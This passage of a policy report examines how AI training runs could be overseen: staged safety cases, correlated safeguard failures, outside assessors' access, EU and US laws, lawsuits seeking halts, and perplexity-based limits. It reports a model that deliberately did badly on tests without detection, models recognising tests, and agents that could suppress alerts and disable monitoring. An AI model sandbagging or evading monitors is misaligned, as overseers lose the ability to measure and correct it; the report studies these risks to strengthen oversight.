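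The best way to address the problem is to train in small steps, with a review after each. In August, OpenAI kept its largest run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones, and a developer can similarly divide a single run into stages. Evidence from a model after one week of training is probably a better guide to the second week than to the eighth.

Small steps can add up to a large change. Suppose a model oversteps its authorisation in 1 per cent of test tasks, and the developer allows each training step that raises this rate by no more than 0.3 percentage points. After ten steps the rate could be 4 per cent, although the model passed every review. A fixed ceiling of 2 per cent would stop that run at the fourth step. The safety case therefore has to set the ceiling before training starts, and reviewers should compare each version with it as well as with the previous version.

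Smaller steps are also harder to measure. In a test of 1,000 tasks, a rise in the failure rate from 1 to 1.3 per cent means 13 failures instead of 10, which could easily be chance. The developer needs much larger tests to notice a change of that size, or it will approve steps without knowing whether the model got worse. If an ability appears suddenly, the review will come after the model has it, so the safeguards at each step need to be strong enough for a somewhat more capable model than the developer expects.

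A good score on alignment tests is also weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested. The developer could sensibly decide in advance that if the model recognises more than, say, 5 per cent of the tests, a good score no longer counts in favour of the run. But the measured rate may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

The developer can instead rely more on evidence that doesn't depend on the model behaving naturally. Engineers can test containment by telling a strong model to try its hardest to get out. It doesn't matter much whether the model knows it is being tested, as long as it really tries. Real effort is harder to guarantee from a model like GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI found could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. Using several models as attackers would help, and so would having people look for gaps.

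### When safeguards fail together

OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. Suppose a developer has three layers, and each misses 10 per cent of serious attempts. If the layers fail independently, the probability that an attempt gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in 1,000.

If the layers fail for the same reason, they may all miss the same attempts. Each layer still stops 90 per cent of attempts, so at most 10 per cent, or 100 out of 1,000, would get through.

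Even a small weakness shared by all the layers lets many more attempts through. Suppose each of three layers misses 10 per cent of attempts overall. If a common cause defeats all three in 1 per cent of attempts, and they otherwise fail independently, about 1.07 per cent of attempts get through, more than ten times the figure for fully independent layers. A fourth layer with the same weakness would lower this only to about 1.01 per cent, so the developer would gain far more by removing the shared cause.

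This could happen in AI training if, for example, a developer uses closely related models to review the training tasks, test the containment and watch the run, since all of them may have the same blind spot. In August, OpenAI wrote that it expected models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, and it saw this as crucial for safeguards to keep up with capability. It may well be right about how much of the work models will do, but a safety case would then have to show that the defending models don't share the weaknesses of the models they guard against, or of one another.

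A single configuration error could also disable two safeguards, or a mistaken belief about the model could lead engineers to set up all of them badly. On 20 September, the network restrictions and the automatic shutdown both failed. The two failures may have had separate causes, but a safety case that multiplied their failure rates would need evidence that they did.

A developer can test for shared failures by giving all the layers the same planted attempts. If each of three layers misses 100 out of 1,000, about one attempt should get past all three if the failures are independent. If 40 do, the developer should use 4 per cent as the combined miss rate. Testing each layer separately would not reveal this problem. The method covers only the kinds of attempt that engineers think to plant, so the result may still be too optimistic.

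Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety management goal. A developer could set a similar goal for training by requiring that no single fault can defeat every safeguard, even a fault in a model it uses for several jobs.

### An author who wants the run to go ahead

The team that writes a safety case usually wants permission to train. It chooses which tests to run and how to explain bad results, and it may have spent months preparing. Sean Heelan, a security researcher, described OpenAI in a comment quoted by thezvi as starting from "our RL *must* occur" and then trying to minimize incidents. He thought the company should first have to guarantee that training won't interfere with anyone else's systems, and that any difficulty in giving this guarantee is the company's problem.

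A real safety case puts the burden of proof where Heelan wants it, but the team might treat it as a form to complete. Feakins and colleagues discuss a related objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases harm people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. People who have to argue that something is safe may well stop looking for signs that it isn't. Feakins and colleagues reply that, in a proper case, developers collect evidence about risk throughout development, including evidence that counts against the system.

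OpenAI's dissenting report addresses this problem directly by giving somebody the job of finding what the author missed. The vetoes help too, though perhaps by less than their number suggests. If three leaders each spot half of all bad cases and judge independently, one bad case in eight gets past them. If they all trust the same misleading test result, as many as one in two could get past. Some of these leaders are also in charge of research and have their own reasons to want the run. Under the guidelines, the leaders responsible for a run are held accountable in their performance reviews for its safety case and any incident. This gives them a reason to be careful, but it could also tempt them to describe an incident as minor.

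Dissent also depends on how safe employees feel. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and denied firing them for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this and say they had warned colleagues about new designs that could make models harder to understand or control. Whoever is right, an employee asked to write a critical report about such a design might now be more cautious.

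David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and blamed the company's culture more than its rules, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, where backup systems keep human errors from causing disasters. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety practices. Feakins and colleagues argue that a safe organisation matters more as models become more capable. By these standards, a training safety case should include evidence about the company itself, such as how often reviewers have stopped a run and what happened to the people who objected.

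### What OpenAI has put into practice

By November, OpenAI had some of these measures in place. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central system, Control Room, that can stop any research task within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Any task in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety justification. If Control Room breaks down, frontier models in research stop responding until it works again. OpenAI was about to extend this rule to its other research.

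This is much faster than in September, when stopping the run took two hours or more. It also follows good safety practice, because a fault in the system stops the model instead of leaving it running unsupervised. But the 35 seconds begin only after a person or a monitor decides to act, so the safety case still has to show that one of them will notice the problem and make that decision.

OpenAI says the stage reviews and the ban on live internet access during frontier training are also current practice. When the September guidelines came out, OpenAI said it was already putting them into effect and expected to revise them over the following weeks. In November, it listed safety cases among the new processes it had introduced. But it has not made clear whether every large run now gets a dissenting report and a review by several people with vetoes, or whether an "approved safety justification"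 is a full argument or a short form. Safety cases as rigorous as those in nuclear power remain an aspiration.

No frontier developer appears to have published a full safety case for a training run. Anthropic's risk reports come closest, since they set out arguments and evidence about particular models, but they assess existing models, not whether to train the next one. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the board's Safety and Security Committee and auditors should be able to see the cases, and the public should receive reports after serious incidents. OpenAI's account includes no commitment to publish the cases. Without one, outsiders would learn what OpenAI had assumed about a run only after something had gone wrong.

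## Who outside the company can check or stop a training run?

OpenAI has not promised to publish its safety cases, so outsiders can check a training run only if the law requires the company to allow it, the company invites them or a court orders it. The AI laws of the EU, California and New York give no regulator a clear power to forbid a developer from training a withheld model further. A judge could order a halt, and plaintiffs in several lawsuits are asking for something close to that, but none has won it so far.

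### Where legal duties begin

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. The law presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52 Procedure*, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting this condition, or of when "it becomes known that it will be met". Developers usually know before the condition is met, because they reserve computing power for large runs in advance, as lawmakers noted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*.

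Suppose a 90-day run will use 10²⁶ calculations at a steady rate. It crosses the threshold of 10²⁵ on day 9, so the notice is due by day 23 at the latest, with 67 days of training left. The Commission would then know about the model, but the notice doesn't give it a say in whether the run continues.

A developer with no plans to sell the model in Europe might not have to send the notice, because the Act covers developers who place models on the EU market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in SpringLex's *Article 52 Procedure*, also excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

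The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a developer also places a model on the market by building it into its own AI system and putting that system into service. Purely internal processes are exempt, unless the model has systemic risk. A developer could therefore owe the full duties for a withheld model that its staff use in Europe. If only staff in California use it, EU law probably doesn't apply.

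Much of the detail is in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a rule against dangerous training. Companies that sign agree to "only proceed with the development" of a model, or sell or use it, if its risks are acceptable. They must define measurable levels of risk, leave a safety margin and run lighter tests at set points during development.

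But each company defines "acceptable" for itself, and the full risk assessment and the report to the Commission's AI Office are due only before a model goes on sale. The report has to describe how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. The Code also covers development after release, so it should apply to further RL on a base model that European customers already use. A company can more easily keep a new base model out of the Code's scope if nobody outside the company has used it.

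The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's *Article 93* allows it to request that a developer reduce a risk that an official evaluation found serious, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The article does not mention stopping training. The Commission could argue that a pause is one way to reduce a risk, but a developer would reply that the strong measures the article names all concern the market. The clearer route is for the developer to offer, during talks with the Commission, to pause training. The Commission can then make that promise binding.

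California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. It applies to any company that has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, defined as one that takes more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Later RL counts towards the total, so a successor built on an old base model includes the calculations used to train that base. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they review their safeguards before they release a model "or use it extensively internally".

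These developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The state could therefore learn about a model like Anthropic's Model 2 even though no customer can use it. But the summaries are confidential, and the office can't order a company to stop training in response to a summary. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company that trains frontier models.

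New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Later amendments removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Even the original ban covered only deployment, so a developer could have kept training a model it withheld.

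| Law | When duties begin | Operative words | Can anyone order a halt to training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Before or during training, if the model is for the EU market; possibly at internal use | Notice once "it becomes known that it will be met" | No express power; the Commission may request "mitigation measures" |
| EU Code of Practice | During development, for companies that sign | "only proceed with the development" if risks are acceptable | The company decides |
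| California SB 53 | At the start of training, with further duties at internal use and release | "trained, or initiated the training of"; "use it extensively internally" | No; the attorney general can seek fines |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027, largely as in California | Ban on "unreasonable risk of critical harm" removed before taking effect | No; the state can seek fines |

### The assessors inside OpenAI

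A company can also invite outside scrutiny. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, the day California sued the company. Zvi Mowshowitz collected the terms of the agreements.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, saved versions from training, training data, monitoring systems; six people for four months | Two reports, after OpenAI has had a chance to request redactions |
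| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | Saved versions and records of training, tests and monitoring from that run | Reports to come |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests, results and safety case documents, for six weeks | Nothing about models that exist only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Embedded researchers using Goodfire's own tools | General findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

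Apollo's work is the most directly relevant to withheld models. Its four claims concern what training rewarded, how models behave in strong tests and in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion. The claim that no model has attempted subversion during internal use will be hard to prove because it requires showing that something never happened. If Apollo relies on OpenAI's monitoring records, it could miss attempts that the monitors failed to detect.

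The rules on publication could have been more restrictive. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions weaken its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The limit on using what employees say protects OpenAI from one employee's mistake, but it also makes it harder to report a concern that only employees know about.

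Transluce's terms are more worrying because they prevent it from publicly discussing models that the public can't use. Outside findings are most useful for those models, since the public can test a released model for itself, at least to some extent.

OpenAI has given outside assessors less access than it promised. On 12 September, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An employee who notices something odd in a training run can search internal messages and ask whoever is responsible, but the assessors have no access to OpenAI's Slack, the company's internal chat system, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment and asked to analyse internal incidents, but the first phase covered only one training run.

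Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise, and nobody had a good answer. All three researchers see the agreements as a retreat from that promise.

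That judgement may prove too harsh if the pilot leads to something larger. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a second assessment in early 2027, with broader access and with information on how test results affect release decisions. METR may also do a wider study of OpenAI's monitors, though the two have not agreed on its scope. Even then, assessors would investigate and report, and the terms don't give them a veto over training.

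Anthropic has let outsiders study some models that customers can't use, such as the early version of Model 3 that METR tested. This is useful, but access to a model for testing is narrower than employee-level access to the company, so it doesn't show that Anthropic has kept its pledge.

OpenAI said its new assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, ITPro reports. President Trump signed the accord on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so an auditor who found a dangerous training run could warn the company's board but could not force the company to stop the run.

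### Asking a judge

California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack seeks an order that OpenAI stop breaking the law, test and develop its models safely, and pay for its violations, according to Reuters. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices the state calls risky. The lawsuit does not ask for a halt to training. If California wins, a judge could set conditions for future training runs, and a developer that could not meet them would have to stop. But that would come at the end of a case that began only in November.

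California may also be able to pressure OpenAI. When Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, OpenAI signed a binding agreement to have a committee review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. The committee is internal, but the state could go to court if OpenAI ignored the agreement.

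Florida has asked for something much closer to a ban. On 28 September its attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a 39-page motion for a temporary injunction in a case he had brought in June, mainly about harm to ChatGPT's users. Among other things, he wants the court to bar OpenAI from developing any AI model "without independent third-party guardrails and approval", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). Uthmeier cited Altman's call for the industry to slow down, and described the motion as a rare request for an injunction that the defendants "themselves have publicly endorsed", as quoted in Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*.

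Florida's request would cover a withheld model because it applies to development as well as release. But "any" model would include small and harmless ones, and a judge may hesitate to stop all of OpenAI's development over a case about chatbots. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI had noted that it had already paused training of its most capable models, but it resumed that training three days after Florida filed.

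Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, also mostly over harm to users. They want a court to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. No developer can currently prove that, so a judge who applied the condition literally would halt that development. A more cautious judge might find the condition too vague to enforce.

The broadest request is for a judge to stop five companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Four nonprofits, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court in November. They argue in their complaint that the companies know there is "no reliable method to control their AI systems",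 as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair competition, which private plaintiffs can use only if they have lost money or property. This is presumably why they say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with harms from AI. They also have to persuade a judge that a general business law can support a freeze on an entire field of research. The case has only just begun and seems unlikely to succeed in full, though a judge who rejected the freeze could still order something narrower, such as better-sealed test environments.

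### Models that nobody outside knows about

All these checks are weak mainly because outsiders can't ask questions about a model they have never heard of. The European Commission can add an unreported model to its systemic-risk list only after it "becomes aware" of the model. OpenAI selects the models its assessors see. A court can order a company to hand over documents, but only if somebody knows enough to bring a case.

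State investigators depend heavily on what a company discloses, as California's investigation of OpenAI shows. Attorney General Bonta's complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. When the state subpoenaed more information, OpenAI answered with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages, according to the complaint as quoted by The Vanguard USA. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state. If an attorney general struggles to get details of publicly known incidents, discovering a secret model would be much harder.

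A better rule would require developers to tell a regulator privately before they start any very large training run, whether or not they plan to sell the result. The EU's two-week notice is close to this, and extending it to models not meant for the market would remove much of the difference. The regulator would know which models to ask about, and thieves would not learn of them from an announcement. The rule would also need to cover long RL runs on existing models, and somebody would have to check that companies report honestly.

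### The case against outside control

Adding Apollo's six people to the large staff OpenAI already trusts with a model's secrets only slightly increases the risk of a leak. Assessors can also work on the company's own machines without taking anything away. Developers can reasonably worry about leaks and should choose assessors carefully, but secrecy is a poor reason to let the company decide what they may investigate.

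Speed is a harder problem. GPT-6.2 Astra appeared 50 days after OpenAI cancelled its predecessor, and Transluce's assessment alone takes six weeks. A regulator that started from nothing each time would often finish after the run had ended. It could do better by agreeing on conditions before training starts and having the run stop automatically if the developer breaks one. The developer might still lose several weeks while officials decided whether it could restart, but that delay seems acceptable for a model the developer itself considers too dangerous to release.

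Regulators may also lack the expertise to judge a training run. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who drafted the EU Code's safety chapter praised the AI Office's staff but said there were too few of them, and that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier. They wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute, which hired researchers from leading AI companies by recruiting quickly and paying far more than governments usually do. So governments can get the expertise if they are willing to pay for it, and a regulator needs less of it if the developer has to prove its case.

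OpenAI accepts some outside checking but has resisted giving regulators the final decision. In June it proposed mandatory federal evaluations of the most capable models before public release, but argued that the government should not decide whether a company may deploy them, according to CSO Online (2026). An evaluation before release would come too late to affect training, and might never happen for a withheld model. OpenAI has also backed California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. It says it will advocate for international standards on "when and how development should slow or stop", which goes further than its June proposal but leaves open who would enforce them.

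The most influential objection in Washington is that rivals abroad would keep training. A state court can't stop a Chinese developer, and an order against OpenAI alone wouldn't even stop Anthropic. OpenAI similarly told Florida that policy should apply to the entire industry. Phil Aroneanu, who runs the Irreplaceable Education Fund, answers that a pause need not weaken the United States if Washington negotiates an agreement with Beijing, according to UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models*. He also wants government inspectors with authority to halt prohibited work, since restricting public release would not be enough. Foreign rivalry is a much stronger argument against a long national freeze than against a power to stop one dangerous run for a few weeks, which is all a regulator would need in many cases.

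## Could developers agree on a limit to training?

The objection that a rival would keep training is much weaker if the rival has agreed to stop at the same point. In the second half of 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for limits on AI progress, but they disagreed about what to limit and who should enforce the limits.

### Proposals from a slower pace to a full stop

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) made the mildest proposal. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, but wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan begins with placing outside evaluators in each company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

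Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed a much firmer law. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the law would require developers to assess the risks when they start training a frontier model and would let authorities halt training that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Amodei wants this wait to prevent full "recursive self-improvement", in which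 AI builds its own successors without human involvement.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the wait, during which it can still use a new model for safety and security research. It also moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and says it will wait longer if its safeguards aren't ready. Six weeks is much shorter than the year or two Amodei hoped for in September.

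In July, employees of AI companies wrote a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking for government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. AI Futures Project takes pacing to mean controlling when developers in one country, or worldwide, may build AI above a chosen level of capability. The letter is hard to rank by strictness because it asks for tools for slowing down, which have no effect until somebody uses them.

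Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November that developers agree on "common limits" and commit not to cross them until they could understand and monitor their models better.

Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, extended the idea to limits on how far AI may surpass people. They argued that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if nobody could understand it, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control of its future.

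David Manheim, an AI policy researcher, thinks there is so much risk and uncertainty that developers should start by halting all training until they have agreed on rules. The nonprofits suing five AI companies in California want a court to impose a freeze on training.

| Proposal | What developers could not do | Who would enforce it | Effect on a withheld model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September | Improve models faster than an agreed rate | Companies and governments, with help from embedded evaluators | More training allowed, at a slower pace |
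| Amodei's proposed law, November | Use a much more capable model to improve the next generation for 60 to 90 days; train models that fail safety standards | A public authority | Delay before it can help with its successor; possible halt to its training |
| Employees' letter, July | Nothing yet | Governments, once they have the tools | None for now |
| Pachocki's common limits | Cross an agreed capability limit before reaching a safety milestone | Not stated | Depends on whether the limit covers reinforcement learning |
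| Altman and Brockman | Build AI too far beyond human ability | Not stated | Depends on where the first limit falls |
| Full stop | Train any more models | Governments or courts | No more training |

Amodei's November proposal is stricter than OpenAI's in that he wants a law, which a public authority could enforce, while OpenAI would rely on standards agreed between developers. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* identifies this as the main difference between the companies.

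Amodei's objection to a pause leaves unclear whether he thinks it would be undesirable only because authoritarian states would carry on, or even if everyone took part. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks him to say which he believes. If Amodei objects only because authoritarian states would carry on, he and the people who want a full stop disagree mostly about whether a worldwide agreement is possible. Otherwise, even a worldwide agreement wouldn't change his mind.

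### What log-perplexity measures

Pachocki wants to base the limits partly on log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next token. For a text of N tokens, the formula is:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the text's first token, p₂ is the probability it gave to the second, and so on. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. The negative logarithms are about 0.69, 0.22 and 1.61, and the log-perplexity is their average, 0.84. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would score 0.

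Perplexity is e raised to that number, or about 2.3 in this example. The model's predictions are roughly as uncertain as a choice among 2.3 equally likely tokens at each step.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki published scores that AI companies normally keep secret. The scores come from a fixed sample of company code that the models had not seen in training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The perplexities in the table assume natural logarithms, as is usual in machine learning.

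| Stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful chain-of-thought reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Solutions to long-open mathematics problems |
| Expected window | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further "transformative" abilities, not yet known |

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for over a year. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that after OpenAI upgraded to a model at about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began arriving one after another in a single Slack thread.

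Pachocki defends the measure by arguing that new and surprising abilities come mainly from better prediction. Ordinary tests of ability soon become too easy to be useful, but prediction scores can keep falling as models get better at predicting. The measure also works the same way whether people or AI systems did the research behind a model.

But the series doesn't show which ability will appear at which score. Pachocki admits that nobody could have predicted that skill at hacking and mathematics would appear below 0.8, and says that OpenAI may not be testing for the abilities that come next. This uncertainty supports having a limit, since a developer can't prepare a specific safeguard against an ability it hasn't thought of, but it also makes any exact number somewhat arbitrary.

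### What would have to happen before anyone crossed the limit

Pachocki's example of a suitable milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. This is sensible because OpenAI's models have become harder to monitor as they have improved. He expects this to continue and models to get better at noticing when they are being tested or trained.

Reuters noted that Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Pachocki also doesn't say where the first limit should be. He expects new abilities in the window of 0.68 to 0.70, so a limit slightly above it would seem natural.

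The lack of an agreed milestone for resuming training is a bigger problem than the lack of a number for the limit. Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI safety writer, argued that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or is likely to find out soon. If he is right, developers would have to either accept weak evidence or stay at the limit for years. They might sign more readily if the milestone were easy to meet, so there is good reason to define it before any developer nears the limit and has a finished training plan to protect.

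Developers may not have long to agree on a limit. Pachocki thinks AI could help produce an avalanche of advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027", and doubts that safety work will speed up enough to keep pace.

### Two equally good models with different scores

Companies divide text into tokens in different ways, which affects the score. Suppose two models predict the same 16,000-character text equally well, with an error of 0.19 per character. Each model's total error is 0.19 × 16,000 = 3,040.

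One company's tokens average 4 characters, so its model reads 4,000 tokens and scores 3,040 ÷ 4,000 = 0.76. The other company's tokens average 3.2 characters, so its model reads 5,000 tokens and scores 3,040 ÷ 5,000 ≈ 0.61. Under a limit of 0.70 per token, the first company could keep training and the second would have to stop, although neither model is better than the other.

Manheim raised this problem on the day Pachocki published, in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, all on OpenAI's side, quickly replied that OpenAI wasn't making a specific proposal and that the difference was easy to adjust for. This didn't entirely satisfy Manheim, who thought a company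 seeking a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave others to explain why the rule needs adjusting.

The adjustment is easy. If both companies divide the total error by the number of characters, each scores 0.19. A limit of 0.70 per token, for tokens of 4 characters, becomes 0.175 per character and applies equally to both companies. Bytes, the units in which computers store text, are even better because they leave less room for argument about what counts as a character.

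OpenAI may need to make the same correction to its own chart. GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the published scores don't allow for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which usually means longer tokens and higher scores, so an uncorrected chart would probably understate progress across the change.

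Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI risk, worries that the shape of the whole curve could be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts it's possible, partly because OpenAI admits its test sample is small. If Ord is right, the curve is a poor guide to how soon models will reach 0.70. Developers could still agree on a limit, but they would want a larger sample first.

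### What a better unit can't repair

Even with error per byte, companies would need to test their models on the same text. OpenAI's sample comes from its own code, so its models may have an advantage if they trained on similar material. Code is also a strange choice if the concern is biology. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki himself lists differences in test data and training data among the measure's weaknesses.

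An independent body could solve much of this by keeping a varied set of recent texts secret and testing every company's base model on them. The texts need to be secret because a company that knew them could train its model to do badly on them. Stein-Perlman thinks it is easy to raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities a company cares about. Manheim agrees that a company could deliberately raise perplexity on a particular dataset, but thinks most other measures would be easier to manipulate.

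The measure also has an unknown floor, since some text is impossible to predict with certainty. Suppose the floor for OpenAI's sample were 0.60. A fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would then cut the avoidable error by about a fifth, from 0.39 to 0.31, while an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would cut it by half, from 0.16 to 0.08. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in intelligence near the floor, so equally spaced limits might allow increasingly large leaps.

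The most serious weakness is that log-perplexity measures only the base model. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from reinforcement learning and other training after the base model was finished. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed all of that progress.

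This matters a lot for a withheld model like GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI could do any amount of RL without changing the base model's score. A company that reached a perplexity limit would also have more reason to focus on RL, which can make a misaligned model worse. Pachocki proposes "other measurements" alongside perplexity, and these would need to cover RL from the start.

A perplexity limit wouldn't stop research on better methods either. Stein-Perlman warns that companies could keep improving their algorithms under the limit, which could lead to a sudden jump in capabilities when it lifted or if someone stole the methods. He would prefer caps on computing power or, failing that, mandatory delays before a company uses a new model.

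A cap on computing power would become less strict as methods improve, because developers could do more with the same computer. If efficiency doubled every year, a fixed cap would allow eight times as much effective training after three years. A perplexity limit would take those gains into account, because it applies to the resulting model's performance. Developers could use both, with the cap slowing research and the perplexity limit catching an unexpectedly good base model.

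### Checking that everyone keeps to it

OpenAI calculates its scores on internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Anthropic's commitments are just as hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the run begin in January. The post accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company told investors about a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

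The 14-day wait would be even harder to check because safety research is exempt. A better method for finding flawed RL tasks, for example, makes a model safer and probably also makes the next one more capable. For now, Anthropic decides whether such work counts as safety research.

Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. An evaluator with access to a company's computers could run a secret test on each saved version of a base model. Log-perplexity suits this test because it tends to fall fairly smoothly during pretraining, so a company can predict when it will reach the limit and stop in time. The evaluator would also need records of all the company's large computers to be sure there was no second run elsewhere. OpenAI's and Anthropic's evaluators don't yet have the access that ordinary employees have, let alone the access these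 checks would require.

Good checks would change the incentives. Earlier in the year, each company had reason to train if it thought the other would. Altman and Brockman described the same problem when they wrote that OpenAI's September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that the company didn't know whether rivals followed comparable standards. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that they want shared standards so that cautious developers don't fall behind careless ones.

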